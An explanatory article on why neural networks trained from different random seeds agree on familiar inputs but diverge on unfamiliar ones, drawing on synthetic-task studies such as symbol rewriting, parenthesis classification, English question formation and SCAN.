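# Disagreement between random seeds outside the training distribution on synthetic tasks

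## Random seeds, synthetic tasks and what it means for runs to match

Neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting points often score almost identically on familiar kinds of input but give very different answers on unfamiliar ones. Researchers have studied this disagreement largely on synthetic tasks, which are small artificial problems, because the experimenter wrote the rule and can check every answer against it. Someone who trains a network several times and gets the same answer each time may be inclined to believe that answer, and researchers can use tasks with a known rule to measure how strongly such agreement suggests that the answer is correct.

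### What a seed controls

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, a program sets the weights at random. It then takes a small batch of examples, each an input paired with the correct output, compares the network's outputs with the correct ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After thousands of these steps, the error is usually small and the experimenter stops. A run is one complete training process and the model it produces.

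The random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, which expands one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that using the same seed therefore makes training repeatable, provided the rest of the computing environment stays the same. The sequence determines the starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive. Many networks also use dropout, which sets some of the network's internal outputs to zero at random during training, and the seed determines which ones.

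In some experiments, the seed also determines the training examples. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward along a sequence of symbols, to keep a running sum modulo 5. Each batch consisted of newly drawn sequences, so the seed determined both the stream of training data and the starting weights.

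Everything else stays the same: the architecture, network size, step size, batch size and the rule that produces the right answers.

Researchers differ in what a single seed controls. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports some experiments in which the seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, and others in which it sets only the weights. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) uses separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, tries every combination of the two, and finds that they contribute about equally to the variation in scores.

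Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, also varied the starting weights and the data order separately on a synthetic task. They trained 270 transformers (the architecture behind current large language models) to classify strings of parentheses, crossing five seeds for the weights with three for the data order in each of 18 configurations. All 270 runs reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On an unfamiliar kind of string, changing either seed alone often moved accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over ninety. At least on this task, then, varying only the starting weights or only the data order is enough to produce large disagreements between runs.

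A tiny initial difference can also make two runs disagree. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares pairs of image classifiers trained with the same random choices, except for a slight change to one starting weight in one of the two networks. After a short training, they disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions. It therefore makes little sense to ask what is special about a particular seed number. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) warns that even a second run of its code with the same seeds, which reproduces the data exactly, may not reproduce every trained weight, because the code does not force graphics processors to do their arithmetic identically each time.

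### Known rules and withheld inputs

On a synthetic task, the generating rule determines the correct answer for any input the experimenter constructs, including inputs far outside the training data. If two runs instead disagree about a blurred photograph, it may be unclear which is right or whether there is a right answer, because the label came from a person and nobody can write down the rule that person followed.

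The experimenter also decides what the training data leave out. In a large collection of ordinary text, it is hard to be sure that a given construction never occurs. But a program that generates training data can be written never to produce an input longer than ten symbols, and the experimenter can then test the trained model on inputs of eleven. The drawback is that the data are artificial. The results show what ordinary training can do, but not whether the same thing happens on natural data.

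An input is in-distribution if it comes from the procedure that generated the training examples, even if that exact input was not among them. An input is off-distribution (most papers write "out-of-distribution", or OOD) if that procedure never or almost never generates inputs of its kind. Examples include inputs longer than those in training and inputs that combine familiar parts in ways withheld from training.

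Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a run gives the same answer as the generating rule. Spread is how much accuracy varies across runs. Researchers report it as a range from lowest to highest or as a standard deviation, which is roughly a run's typical distance from the average. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two runs give the same answer, right or wrong.

The accuracy of two runs and the agreement between their predictions usually can't be inferred from each other. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of two runs of a language model that both score 60% while only 20% of their predictions coincide. This can happen with ten questions if one run answers only questions 1 to 6 correctly and the other only questions 5 to 10. Both score 60% and the spread between them is zero, but they give the same answer on just two questions.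 Conversely, two runs that give the same wrong answer to every question agree completely and have an accuracy of zero.

### Fifty runs on a symbol-rewriting task

Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) gave an early and unusually clear demonstration of disagreement between seeds in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*. They used networks that are tiny by current standards and trained one configuration 50 times on a single artificial task, with a different seed each time.

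The network must replace each symbol in an input string with a fixed number of letters from that symbol's own output alphabet, keeping the order of the input. In Weber and colleagues' simplest example, A stands for consonants, B stands for vowels, and each symbol becomes two letters. The input BA then has many valid outputs, including "aupt" and "eidg", but "ptau" is invalid because the consonants come first. The actual task had 40 input symbols, each with an output alphabet of 16 letters, and each symbol became three letters. Weber and colleagues generated the data by picking at random among the valid outputs, so that a network could not succeed by memorizing pairs. They counted any valid output as correct.

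The training set held 100,000 samples. Inputs were 5 to 10 symbols long, and no symbol occurred twice in the same input. The generating rule requires neither restriction. A network that has learned which output alphabet belongs to which symbol, and nothing about length or repetition, should handle BAB (for example, by producing "auptio") as easily as BA, although nothing like BAB appears in training.

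Weber and colleagues built four test sets of 2,000 inputs each. The standard set followed the training recipe. The repeat set kept the lengths of 5 to 10 but allowed symbols to repeat. The short set had inputs of 1 to 4 symbols, and the long set had inputs of 11 to 15. The table below shows accuracies in percent, with two individual runs in the last two rows.

| | Standard | Repeat | Short | Long |
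|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 50 runs | 99.85 | 86.67 | 64.36 | 32.09 |
| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 13.39 | 18.61 | 20.63 |
| Lowest run | 99.73 | 45.70 | 32.80 | 0.15 |
| Highest run | 99.88 | 99.85 | 96.35 | 97.60 |
| Seed 5740 | 99.86 | 45.70 | 56.55 | 97.60 |
| Seed 10000 | 99.86 | 98.55 | 32.80 | 0.15 |

Forty symbols yield about 79 million inputs of length 5 with no repeated symbol, and about 3 quadrillion of length 10, so nearly every standard test input was new to the runs. The results in the standard column therefore don't come from memorizing inputs. All 50 runs generalized about equally well to new inputs of the kind they were trained on.

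On the other sets the standard deviation is several hundred times larger. Part of the weak average on long inputs probably comes from the scoring, since one wrong letter makes the whole output invalid and a long input requires 33 to 45 letters. A run that got each letter right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a valid output for only about three in ten long inputs. The scoring doesn't explain the failures on the short set, where outputs have only 3 to 12 letters. The average run failed on more than a third of the short inputs, even though they have only one to four symbols and look easier than anything in training.

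The runs from seeds 5740 and 10000 had the same standard score to two decimal places, but they performed very differently on other inputs. Of the 50 runs, the one from seed 5740 was the best on long inputs and the worst on repeated symbols. The run from seed 10000 handled repeated symbols almost perfectly but was the worst on both short and long inputs. An experimenter who had only the standard test set would have no reason to prefer one run to the other, or to suspect that they differed.

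Weber and colleagues did not measure agreement, and doing so here would take some care, because two runs can both produce valid outputs and still write different strings. But the accuracies of seeds 5740 and 10000 are enough to show that their outputs rarely matched on long inputs. Of the 2,000 long inputs, seed 5740 gave a valid output on 1,952 and seed 10000 on 3. Identical outputs must be both valid or both invalid, so at most 3 + 48 = 51 can match, under 3% of the set. Similar accuracies imply much less about agreement. Seeds 2787 and 14932 scored 42.05% and 42.20% on short inputs, and they could have succeeded on nearly the same inputs or on entirely different ones.

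The contrast between seeds 5740 and 10000 was part of a wider pattern. Across the 50 runs, those with higher accuracy on the repeat set tended to have lower accuracy on the long set (correlation -0.71). This makes it hard to rank the runs by how well they generalize. No run did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, and the highest average any run reached across them was 79.52%.

Weber and colleagues don't explain the negative correlation. One possibility is that the network can keep its place while writing the output in two ways: by counting positions or by tracking which symbols it has already rewritten. Both methods work on every training input because no symbol repeats within an input. A network that counts positions would still handle repeated symbols but might fail past position ten, while one that tracks symbols would handle longer inputs but fail when a symbol repeated. The study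 didn't examine the networks' internals to check this, so it is a guess.

Weber and colleagues trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network common in language processing at the time, with a single layer of size 32. They ended each run when accuracy on in-distribution validation data stopped improving. Because this accuracy barely changed with the learning rate (the step size) or the dropout rate, they chose those two settings using a further validation set of 5,000 off-distribution inputs, with repeated symbols and lengths from 3 to 12. No run trained on these inputs, but the choice favoured settings that did well on unfamiliar inputs on average over several seeds. The off-distribution means are therefore, if anything, inflated, though the spread between seeds was still large.

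Within the year, a second group repeated the experiment on the same data, training each configuration 50 times (Hupkes, Singh and colleagues, 2018, *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*). Their scores were somewhat higher, perhaps because they used larger networks and decided when to stop training using a validation set that included off-distribution inputs. No ordinary network handled all four test sets. When they added a training signal showing which input symbol each output letter came from, accuracy rose and the runs differed much less, which suggests that the original examples did not fully determine this correspondence.

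Both studies concern small recurrent networks on one task, but transformers show the same pattern. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on addition in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, and Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained them on sorting in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. In each paper, every run was perfect at the lengths seen in training, but the runs differed widely on longer inputs.

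## Training data that fit more than one rule

In the symbol-rewriting task, counting positions and tracking symbols would both have worked on every training input, so the training data gave no reason to favour one over the other.

The general name for this situation is underdetermination. Take two rules, f and g, each of which gives an output for every possible input x, and let P(x) be the probability that the procedure behind the training data produces x. The data underdetermine the rule if

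- f(x) = g(x) for every input with P(x) > 0, and
- f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input with P(x) = 0.

Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. The expected loss of rule f is the sum, over all inputs, of P(x) · ℓ(f(x), y(x)), where y(x) is the correct output and ℓ is the loss on a single input. P(x) is zero wherever f and g differ, so those inputs add nothing to the sum and the two rules have the same expected loss. They also have the same accuracy on any in-distribution test, however large, and more data from the same source doesn't distinguish them.

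*What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) uses a weaker condition, under which the two rules need only match on the examples in the training set. It illustrates this with a quiz question: if f(3) = 6, what is f(4)? The answer could be 6 (always answer 6), 7 (add 3), 8 (double), or any other number if the rule is contrived enough. Under this condition, one more example from the same source might show which rule is correct.

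In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use a broader notion for natural data, where nobody can write down the competing rules. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar in-distribution loss. They distinguish this from cases where the training data reward the wrong feature, such as the ink doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. In those cases, repeated runs should all share the same defect, whereas runs of an underspecified procedure may differ.

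### How bias and chance choose

When more than one rule fits the training data, which one a run learns depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to favor some of those rules over others. Where this bias is weak, the random seed determines which rule the run learns.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on a single example, ten a's mapped to twenty b's, and then tested them on slightly shorter and longer strings of a's. Given eleven a's, a network that adds ten would output 21 b's, one that doubles would output 22, and one that has memorized its only training output would produce 20. Of 100 runs of an LSTM with attention (a mechanism that lets the network look back at individual parts of the input), 40 added, 28 doubled and 18 memorized on all the test strings. The other 14 followed none of the three rules perfectly.

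With a training example of twenty a's, 98 of the 100 LSTM runs doubled, and with five a's, 97 memorized. Transformers and convolutional networks memorized in all 100 runs at every length tested, although the single example fit both rules for them too. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a sign that the data fit more than one rule, but agreement doesn't show that the data fit only one, because a strong bias also makes runs agree.

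### Equal counts or proper nesting

The training data in the parenthesis task of Li and colleagues fit two simple rules. Each input is a string of n opening and closing parentheses, and the network must label it True or False. The number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols is o(j), and the number of closing ones is c(j).

- EQUAL-COUNT: True if o(n) = c(n).
- NESTED: True if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

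The extra condition in NESTED means that every closing parenthesis has an earlier opening one to match. Any string that satisfies NESTED also satisfies EQUAL-COUNT, so the rules can only disagree about strings with equal counts in a bad order. One such string is `))((())(`:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( |
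| o(j) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| c(j) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Both counts are 4 at the end, so EQUAL-COUNT gives True. But NESTED gives False, because c(j) exceeds o(j) at positions 1, 2, 3 and 7, and a single violation is enough.

Li and colleagues left all strings on which the two rules disagree out of training. This excluded 167,960 of the roughly one million possible strings of length 20, or 16%. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())()`, and half satisfied neither, like `(())))`. The training set held 200,000 distinct strings of up to 40 symbols, and each run went through the whole set five times. The off-distribution test consisted of 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, scored by NESTED, so a run that follows NESTED scores 100% and a run that follows EQUAL-COUNT scores 0%.

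The 270 runs all performed near-perfectly in-distribution. They used 18 configurations, which varied in the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training.

Li and colleagues found one cluster of runs near 0% accuracy off-distribution and another with high accuracy. They take this as evidence that a model follows a rule either completely or not at all. The counts support that view much better for the one-layer runs than for the deeper ones. Sixty-six runs scored exactly 0%, and 61 of these had one layer. Only 28 runs reached 90%, all with two or three layers, and only three labelled every test string False, as NESTED requires. About 130 of the 180 deeper runs fell in between. Accuracy alone can't show whether a run at 60% mixes several rules or applies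 one imprecisely.

A third, unexpected cluster of eighteen runs scored about 55% and gave nearly identical answers. The answers depended on the first symbol, with True for an opening parenthesis and False for a closing one, a rule Li and colleagues call FIRST-SYMBOL. These runs cannot be using the rule on strings like those in training, because it gets half of the False strings wrong there and would score only about 75%. Li and colleagues suggest that the network learns the rule early in training and later learns to suppress it, but only on the kinds of string it sees. In support, they found that other one-layer runs often passed through a stage with the same 55% score.

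The rule "the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis" is also a simpler description of what these 18 runs do. It fits every training string and gives the same answers as FIRST-SYMBOL on the test strings. It is NESTED with the order checked only at position 1. Checking the first two or three positions would give other rules that fit the training data equally well. Many more rules therefore fit the training set than the two the experimenters had in mind.

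Depth and weight decay strongly influenced which rule the runs learned. No one-layer run learned NESTED. All 18 FIRST-SYMBOL runs were among the 30 one-layer runs without weight decay, while all 60 one-layer runs with weight decay learned EQUAL-COUNT. Two-layer runs tended towards NESTED, and all of them learned it at the stronger weight decay. Three-layer runs varied most, and weight decay pushed them towards EQUAL-COUNT. So weight decay made runs more alike, but which rule they converged on depended on the number of layers. The number of attention heads made no detectable difference. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the task, and all of them scored above 60%, closer to NESTED than to EQUAL-COUNT.

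The rule recorded for a seed also depends on when training stops. Runs that ended near NESTED often settled there long after their in-distribution accuracy had levelled off. An experimenter who stopped training at that plateau, as is common, would have recorded different rules for some of these seeds.

### Predicting the rule from familiar inputs

In-distribution accuracy can't separate the rules, so Li and colleagues examined whether a network's attention heads could. An attention head is a component of a transformer that assigns a weight to each earlier position and passes on information in those proportions. The network gives its label at a marker after the last symbol, so they recorded each head's weights there. They called a head hierarchical if its weights cleanly separated the positions with more closing than opening parentheses so far (1, 2, 3 and 7 in the table) from the rest. The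 head had to do this on at least 80% of the in-distribution strings that contained both kinds of position.

Among the two- and three-layer runs with such a head, 96% labelled more than half of the off-distribution strings as NESTED requires. But the test missed about a third of the runs that met this threshold, because they had no detectable head.

Li and colleagues then compared this with a prediction from the settings alone (depth, heads per layer and weight decay). They measured the probability that a predictor ranks a random run from the NESTED cluster above a random run from outside it, where 0.5 is chance. On held-out runs, the hierarchical heads scored 0.85 and the settings 0.95. The settings had an advantage because their predictor could be fitted to other runs with the same settings. When they held out every run with a given depth and weight decay, the heads fell to 0.73 and the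 settings to 0.54.

Comparing runs with the same depth and weight decay is more informative about disagreement between seeds, because the settings explain almost none of the difference between those runs. In each multilayer combination with mixed outcomes, the median accuracy of the runs without a hierarchical head was no higher than the bottom quartile of the runs with one. Some of the difference between seeds can therefore be seen on familiar inputs by examining the attention weights as well as the answers.

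An attention pattern may predict which rule a model follows without helping the model apply it. Li and colleagues distinguished two kinds of hierarchical head, both more common in runs that followed NESTED. Violation-detecting heads put their weight on the violating positions. Sign-matching heads do so only if the final position is itself a violation, and otherwise put more weight on the non-violating positions. To test whether these patterns helped, they forced all heads to spread their weight evenly over earlier positions and measured accuracy again. Off-distribution accuracy fell in runs with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but rose in runs with sign-matching heads, which had apparently interfered with the rule they predicted.

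This reversal appears when Li and colleagues classify heads by their behaviour on the off-distribution strings, but when they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the predictions, removing either kind tends to lower accuracy. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the off-distribution ones, so the two classifications only partly overlap.

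Flattening the attention reduced in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly with the effect off-distribution (0.24). A researcher who tested only in-distribution strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

### Forming questions in English

Linguists have long studied the same kind of ambiguity. To turn "My walrus can giggle" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "can" to the front. Two rules produce this result: move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results when the subject contains a clause. From "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the main-clause rule correctly gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

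The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with a preference for the main-clause rule, because they all learn it even though they rarely if ever hear questions of the second kind. Others dispute how rare such questions are. Researchers can use neural networks to test which rule a learner without such a built-in preference would adopt.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained six types of recurrent network on 120,000 sentences from a small artificial fragment of English. They trained each type with 100 random sets of starting weights on each of two versions of the language, for a total of 1,200 runs. The networks learned to copy some sentences and to turn others into questions. The researchers left out questions formed from sentences with a clause inside the subject, but included those sentences in the copying task so that the networks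 would be familiar with the structure.

Five of the six types reproduced over 94% of the in-distribution outputs exactly. On the withheld questions, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention usually moved the main auxiliary to the front, while the GRU without attention moved the first auxiliary nearly every time. Most LSTMs with attention also moved the first auxiliary, but one of the 100 followed the main-clause rule almost perfectly. If McCoy and colleagues had trained only that one, they would have drawn the opposite conclusion about LSTMs with attention.

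For these results, McCoy and colleagues scored only the auxiliary at the front of each question, because even the best type of network produced the whole question correctly just 13% of the time. In 24% of the full outputs from the GRUs with attention, the network put the second auxiliary at the front but deleted the first one from inside the sentence, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim". Only 3% moved the second auxiliary to the front and left the first in place, as the main-clause rule requires. A run can therefore score well on the first word without having learned either rule in full.

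Two years later the same group trained more than 3,500 networks, again with 100 runs per type (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*). This time the seed set both the starting weights and the order of the examples. For simple recurrent networks with one kind of attention, the share of withheld questions that began with the main auxiliary ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds. Small design changes also shifted the median share. Keeping the values in an LSTM's memory within fixed bounds, which has no obvious connection to grammar, raised it from 5% to 43%.

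McCoy and colleagues tested whether two types of network could represent both rules by adding sentences that fit only the main-clause rule to one training set and sentences that fit only the first-auxiliary rule to another. Ordinary GRUs and networks built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence both reached 100% first-word accuracy on either set. With only the ambiguous data, the tree networks had a median accuracy of 99% by the main-clause rule and the ordinary GRUs about 1%. The two types therefore differ in which rule they favour when the data fit both, and examples that fit only one rule can override that bias.

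The training objective also affects which rule transformers favour. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compares five objectives on ambiguous data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) summarises that paper as finding that only transformers trained to predict the next word favour the main-clause rule.

Qin and colleagues changed the sentences in the copying task instead. They kept 50,000 ambiguous questions and added 50,000 sentences to copy, varying the proportion in which a clause interrupts the main sentence ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"). In the rest, any extra clause comes at the end. They trained 50 runs on each mixture, and every run was perfect in-distribution. Most runs learned the main-clause rule when all the copied sentences were interrupted, but runs consistently learned the first-auxiliary rule when 99% were uninterrupted.

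A copied sentence gives no information about how to form a question, so both rules fit all the training data in each of these mixtures. The copying task still changed which rule the networks tended to learn.

Mixtures of the two kinds of sentence produced the most disagreement between seeds. With 10% uninterrupted sentences, some runs settled at 100% accuracy as scored by the main-clause rule, some settled at 0%, and others never settled. Qin and colleagues measured instability as the average change in accuracy between checks made every 2,000 steps. In the unstable runs, off-distribution accuracy varied widely while in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect, so the rule recorded for such a run depends partly on when training ended. All the stable runs in these mixtures had learned one of the two rules.

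A stable run hasn't always learned a general rule. Qin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct grammatical structures among the interrupted sentences. With fewer than 5 structures, runs were stable but applied the main-clause rule only to structures like those they had copied. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, runs reliably learned the main-clause rule.

Li and colleagues examined 79 transformers trained by the same recipe, differing essentially only in their seeds. All were perfect in-distribution, but off-distribution they again split into a first-auxiliary group and a main-clause group. Fifty-nine had an attention head that concentrated on the main auxiliary just before the question began. The reported figures imply that about 45 of these 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head, so the head is only a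 partial guide to which rule a model follows. Flattening the head's attention changed off-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

For all these training sets, experimenters deliberately removed the examples that would distinguish between the rules, so the results don't show whether ordinary data are as ambiguous. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, also found large differences between seeds for a language model trained on natural sentences.

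### What makes one of the rules true

If NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT both fit everything the network has seen, whether a run that follows EQUAL-COUNT has made a mistake depends on the standard. One standard is the intended rule, which the experimenter uses to score the withheld inputs. The other is the set of rules that the data support, meaning all those that fit the training distribution. The run can be marked wrong by the first standard, but it has made no mistake by the second.

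The choice of intended rule can reverse the results. If Li and colleagues had scored their test by EQUAL-COUNT, the 66 runs with 0% would have had 100%, and the three perfect runs would have had 0%, with no change to the networks. Agreement between runs would be the same. On this task, then, off-distribution accuracy measures how well a run's bias matches the experimenter's intention, not how well the run learned from its data.

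The data could be said to favour the simplest rule that fits them, but which rule is simplest depends on how simplicity is measured. EQUAL-COUNT needs one comparison at the end of the string and NESTED needs one at every position, so on a natural reading the simplest rule is the one that Li and colleagues score as wrong. Kharitonov and Chaabouni measure simplicity more exactly, as the amount of information needed to transmit a rule's outputs to someone who has the same network and retrains it after each output. A rule has a short description if the network can easily predict its next outputs from the earlier ones. When the single training example had twenty a's, doubling took 0.31 units for an LSTM without attention and memorizing took 57. For convolutional networks, memorizing took essentially none and doubling took more than 346. The measure accounts well for which rule each network tends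 to learn, but it doesn't identify one rule as the simplest for all of them.

A better reason to prefer one rule often comes from outside the training set. English speakers say "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", so the main-clause rule is true of English even if 120,000 training sentences also fit another rule. Someone who wants a network to check computer code needs it to learn NESTED, because code with its parentheses in the wrong order doesn't run. In both cases, the network would learn the right rule only if its bias happened to favor that rule or if it were trained on further data that included the missing cases.

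Synthetic tasks also differ in how far beyond the training data the generating rule determines the answers. A program that labels addition problems by adding the numbers gives an answer for numbers of any length, including lengths absent from training. Li and colleagues' program builds its True strings with one procedure and its False strings with another, and neither ever produces `))((())(`. That string counts as False only because they chose to score the test by NESTED.

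## New combinations of familiar parts

The question-forming experiments tested compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

An experimenter builds such a test by dividing the examples so that every part occurs in the training set but some combinations occur only in the test set. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with questions about films. The training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The two training questions contain every verb, name and question pattern in the test set, but they also fit the rule that "who" questions always ask about directing.

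### Composing two lookup tables

In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) designed a task with little to learn except how to combine parts. A lookup table randomly assigns a different three-bit output to each of the eight three-bit inputs, so a network can only memorize the table. Since inputs and outputs have the same form, the output of one table can serve as the input to another.

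Suppose table g maps 000 to 010 and table c maps 010 to 101. To apply g and then c to 000, a network should look up 000 in g to get 010, then look up 010 in c to get 101. The output must include both results, so the correct output is 010101. If g also maps 010 to 001 and c maps 001 to 000, the correct output for the input 010 is 001000.

There were eight tables and 64 ordered pairs. Each run trained on the single tables for a million examples, then on the single tables and the pairs together for another million. Liška and colleagues withheld two of the eight inputs for each pair, which gave 128 test items. For each test item, training had therefore included both tables in full and the same pair applied to the six other inputs.

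They trained 50,000 runs of one small LSTM, according to the revised version of the paper. Most runs mastered everything in the training set, but average accuracy on the withheld items was 19.6%. Guessing by elimination would give 25%, because no two inputs share an output and the six known answers for a pair therefore leave two candidates for each half of the output. The runs had still learned something about the tables, since networks whose task letters had no consistent connection to the tables averaged only 4.56%.

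About 2% of the 50,000 runs (roughly 1,000) scored above 80%, and 0.75% (roughly 375) scored above 90%. An experimenter who trained only five runs, as in several of the benchmark studies below, would see no score above 80% about nine times in ten.

Such a network may be able to represent the rule despite the low average. In a separate experiment, Liška and colleagues trained the internal states of an even smaller network to follow a step-by-step procedure they had designed. It answered 96% of all single and paired inputs correctly. Ordinary training on inputs and outputs also leads to high accuracy, but only rarely.

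To find out what distinguished the successful runs, Liška and colleagues took one set of starting weights that had led to perfect accuracy and one of the worst sets, and trained 1,000 new runs from each. The two groups had much the same distribution of scores, so the starting weights had no visible effect on the odds of success. They conclude that the random order of tasks and weight updates determined the outcome. This is strong evidence about those two sets, but they were the only ones compared and came from one narrow range, so it is weaker evidence about starting weights in general. On the parenthesis task in the previous section, changing only the starting weights often changed accuracy a great deal.

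Some of the randomness here may also come from sources other than the seed. Each run trained on 40 processors that updated the weights without waiting for one another, so small differences in timing could change the order of updates.

Even the best runs may not have learned the generating rule. Liška and colleagues found that the networks did not generalize well to pairs of tables that were left out of training entirely. The team infers that a successful run treats "gc" as the name of a single task rather than as an instruction to use g and then c. Such a run can get all 128 items right because every pair in the test also appears in training, but it would have no way to interpret a new pair.

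Removing practice on the single tables made both very good and very bad outcomes more common. When Liška and colleagues trained 7,000 runs on pairs alone, 5.55% of them scored above 90%, about seven times the earlier share. More runs also fell to the level of the 4.56% baseline.

### Commands and actions in SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced a larger test, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. The network must translate commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before the action. The grammar has 13 words and six actions and generates 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence.

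Accuracy depends heavily on which commands the experimenter withholds. Lake and Baroni's best network averaged 99.8% when a random fifth of the commands were withheld. In another split, the training set included "turn left" only on its own, along with every combination of the other commands. The best network for that split averaged 90.3% on combinations such as "turn left twice". A third split treated "jump" the same way, and *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (Jiang and Bansal, 2021) lists averages on it of 0% for an LSTM with attention and 1% for a transformer. One likely reason for the difference is that LTURN occurs in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurs only in the answer to "jump".

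Lake and Baroni report averages over five runs, which do not show the spread between runs. They also give a wide range, 18.4% to 94.0% on the random split for simple recurrent networks with attention, but this covers networks of different sizes and dropout rates, so it does not show how far two seeds of the same network differ.

Keysers and colleagues replaced hand-picked splits with a general method. They treat the grammar rules that generate an example as its parts, and the ways those rules apply together as its combinations. Let p(k) be the share of combination k in the training set and q(k) its share in the test set, after a weighting that avoids counting overlapping combinations twice. The divergence between the two sets is

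D = 1 − Σ p(k)^α · q(k)^(1−α), summed over all k.

D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no combination in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.1 for combinations. If one combination makes up the whole test set but only 1% of the training set, D is 1 − 0.01^0.1, or about 0.37. For parts they use the same formula with α = 0.5, which would give 0.9 for these shares. The low α makes D depend mainly on whether a combination occurs in training, and much less on how often.

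A program then assigns examples to the training or test set one at a time. It keeps the divergence of the parts at or below 0.02 and makes the divergence of the combinations as large as possible, about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues call these maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits and made three for SCAN. The three architectures they tested averaged at least 99.9% on a random split of SCAN and between 1% and 6% on the MCD splits. With averages that low, most runs must be near zero, so a small spread is expected.

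Jiang and Bansal raised accuracy far enough above zero for differences between seeds to appear. They started with a modified transformer that scored 7.66%, 3.25% and 6.12% on the three splits. It often confused new commands with familiar ones. For example, given "jump around left twice", it might produce the sequence for "jump around left thrice", which it had seen in training.

They therefore trained the network to produce two counting sequences alongside the actions. The command "walk left thrice" requires a left turn and a step, repeated three times. The first sequence, 2 2 1 1 0 0, counts the repetitions that remain after the current one. The second, 1 0 1 0 1 0, counts the actions left within each repetition. A program derives both sequences from the grammar, so they give the network information about the generating rule that is only implicit in the actions. At test time the network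 has to predict the counts itself.

The table shows the accuracy of each of five seeds, in percent, after this training. The last column is for the split that withholds long action sequences.

| | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 100.0 | 91.49 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Seed 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.78 | 100.0 |
| Seed 3 | 100.0 | 80.11 | 99.33 | 100.0 |
| Seed 4 | 100.0 | 86.90 | 99.81 | 100.0 |
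| Seed 5 | 99.52 | 91.97 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Accuracy is nearly perfect on every split except MCD2, where runs range from 80% to 100%. Jiang and Bansal examined the errors and found that the MCD2 training set contains no command of the form "X once after Y twice", such as "jump after walk twice", which means WALK WALK JUMP. The counting sequences help with repetitions within one half of a command but much less with a new pairing of two halves, so even with the counts, the training data do not determine how a model will handle these commands.

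This explanation is plausible, but Jiang and Bansal did not test it by restoring the pattern and training again. The explanation also doesn't account for seed 2 on MCD3, which scored 91.78% while the other four scored above 99%. That seed was the only one to reach 100% on MCD2, so a seed that does well with one training set need not do well with another.

If the explanation is right, the effect of a missing combination depends on what else pushes the network towards an answer. The same pattern was missing whether or not the network trained with counting sequences. Without them, it scored 3.25% on MCD2. With them, runs got most of the split right and differed on the rest.

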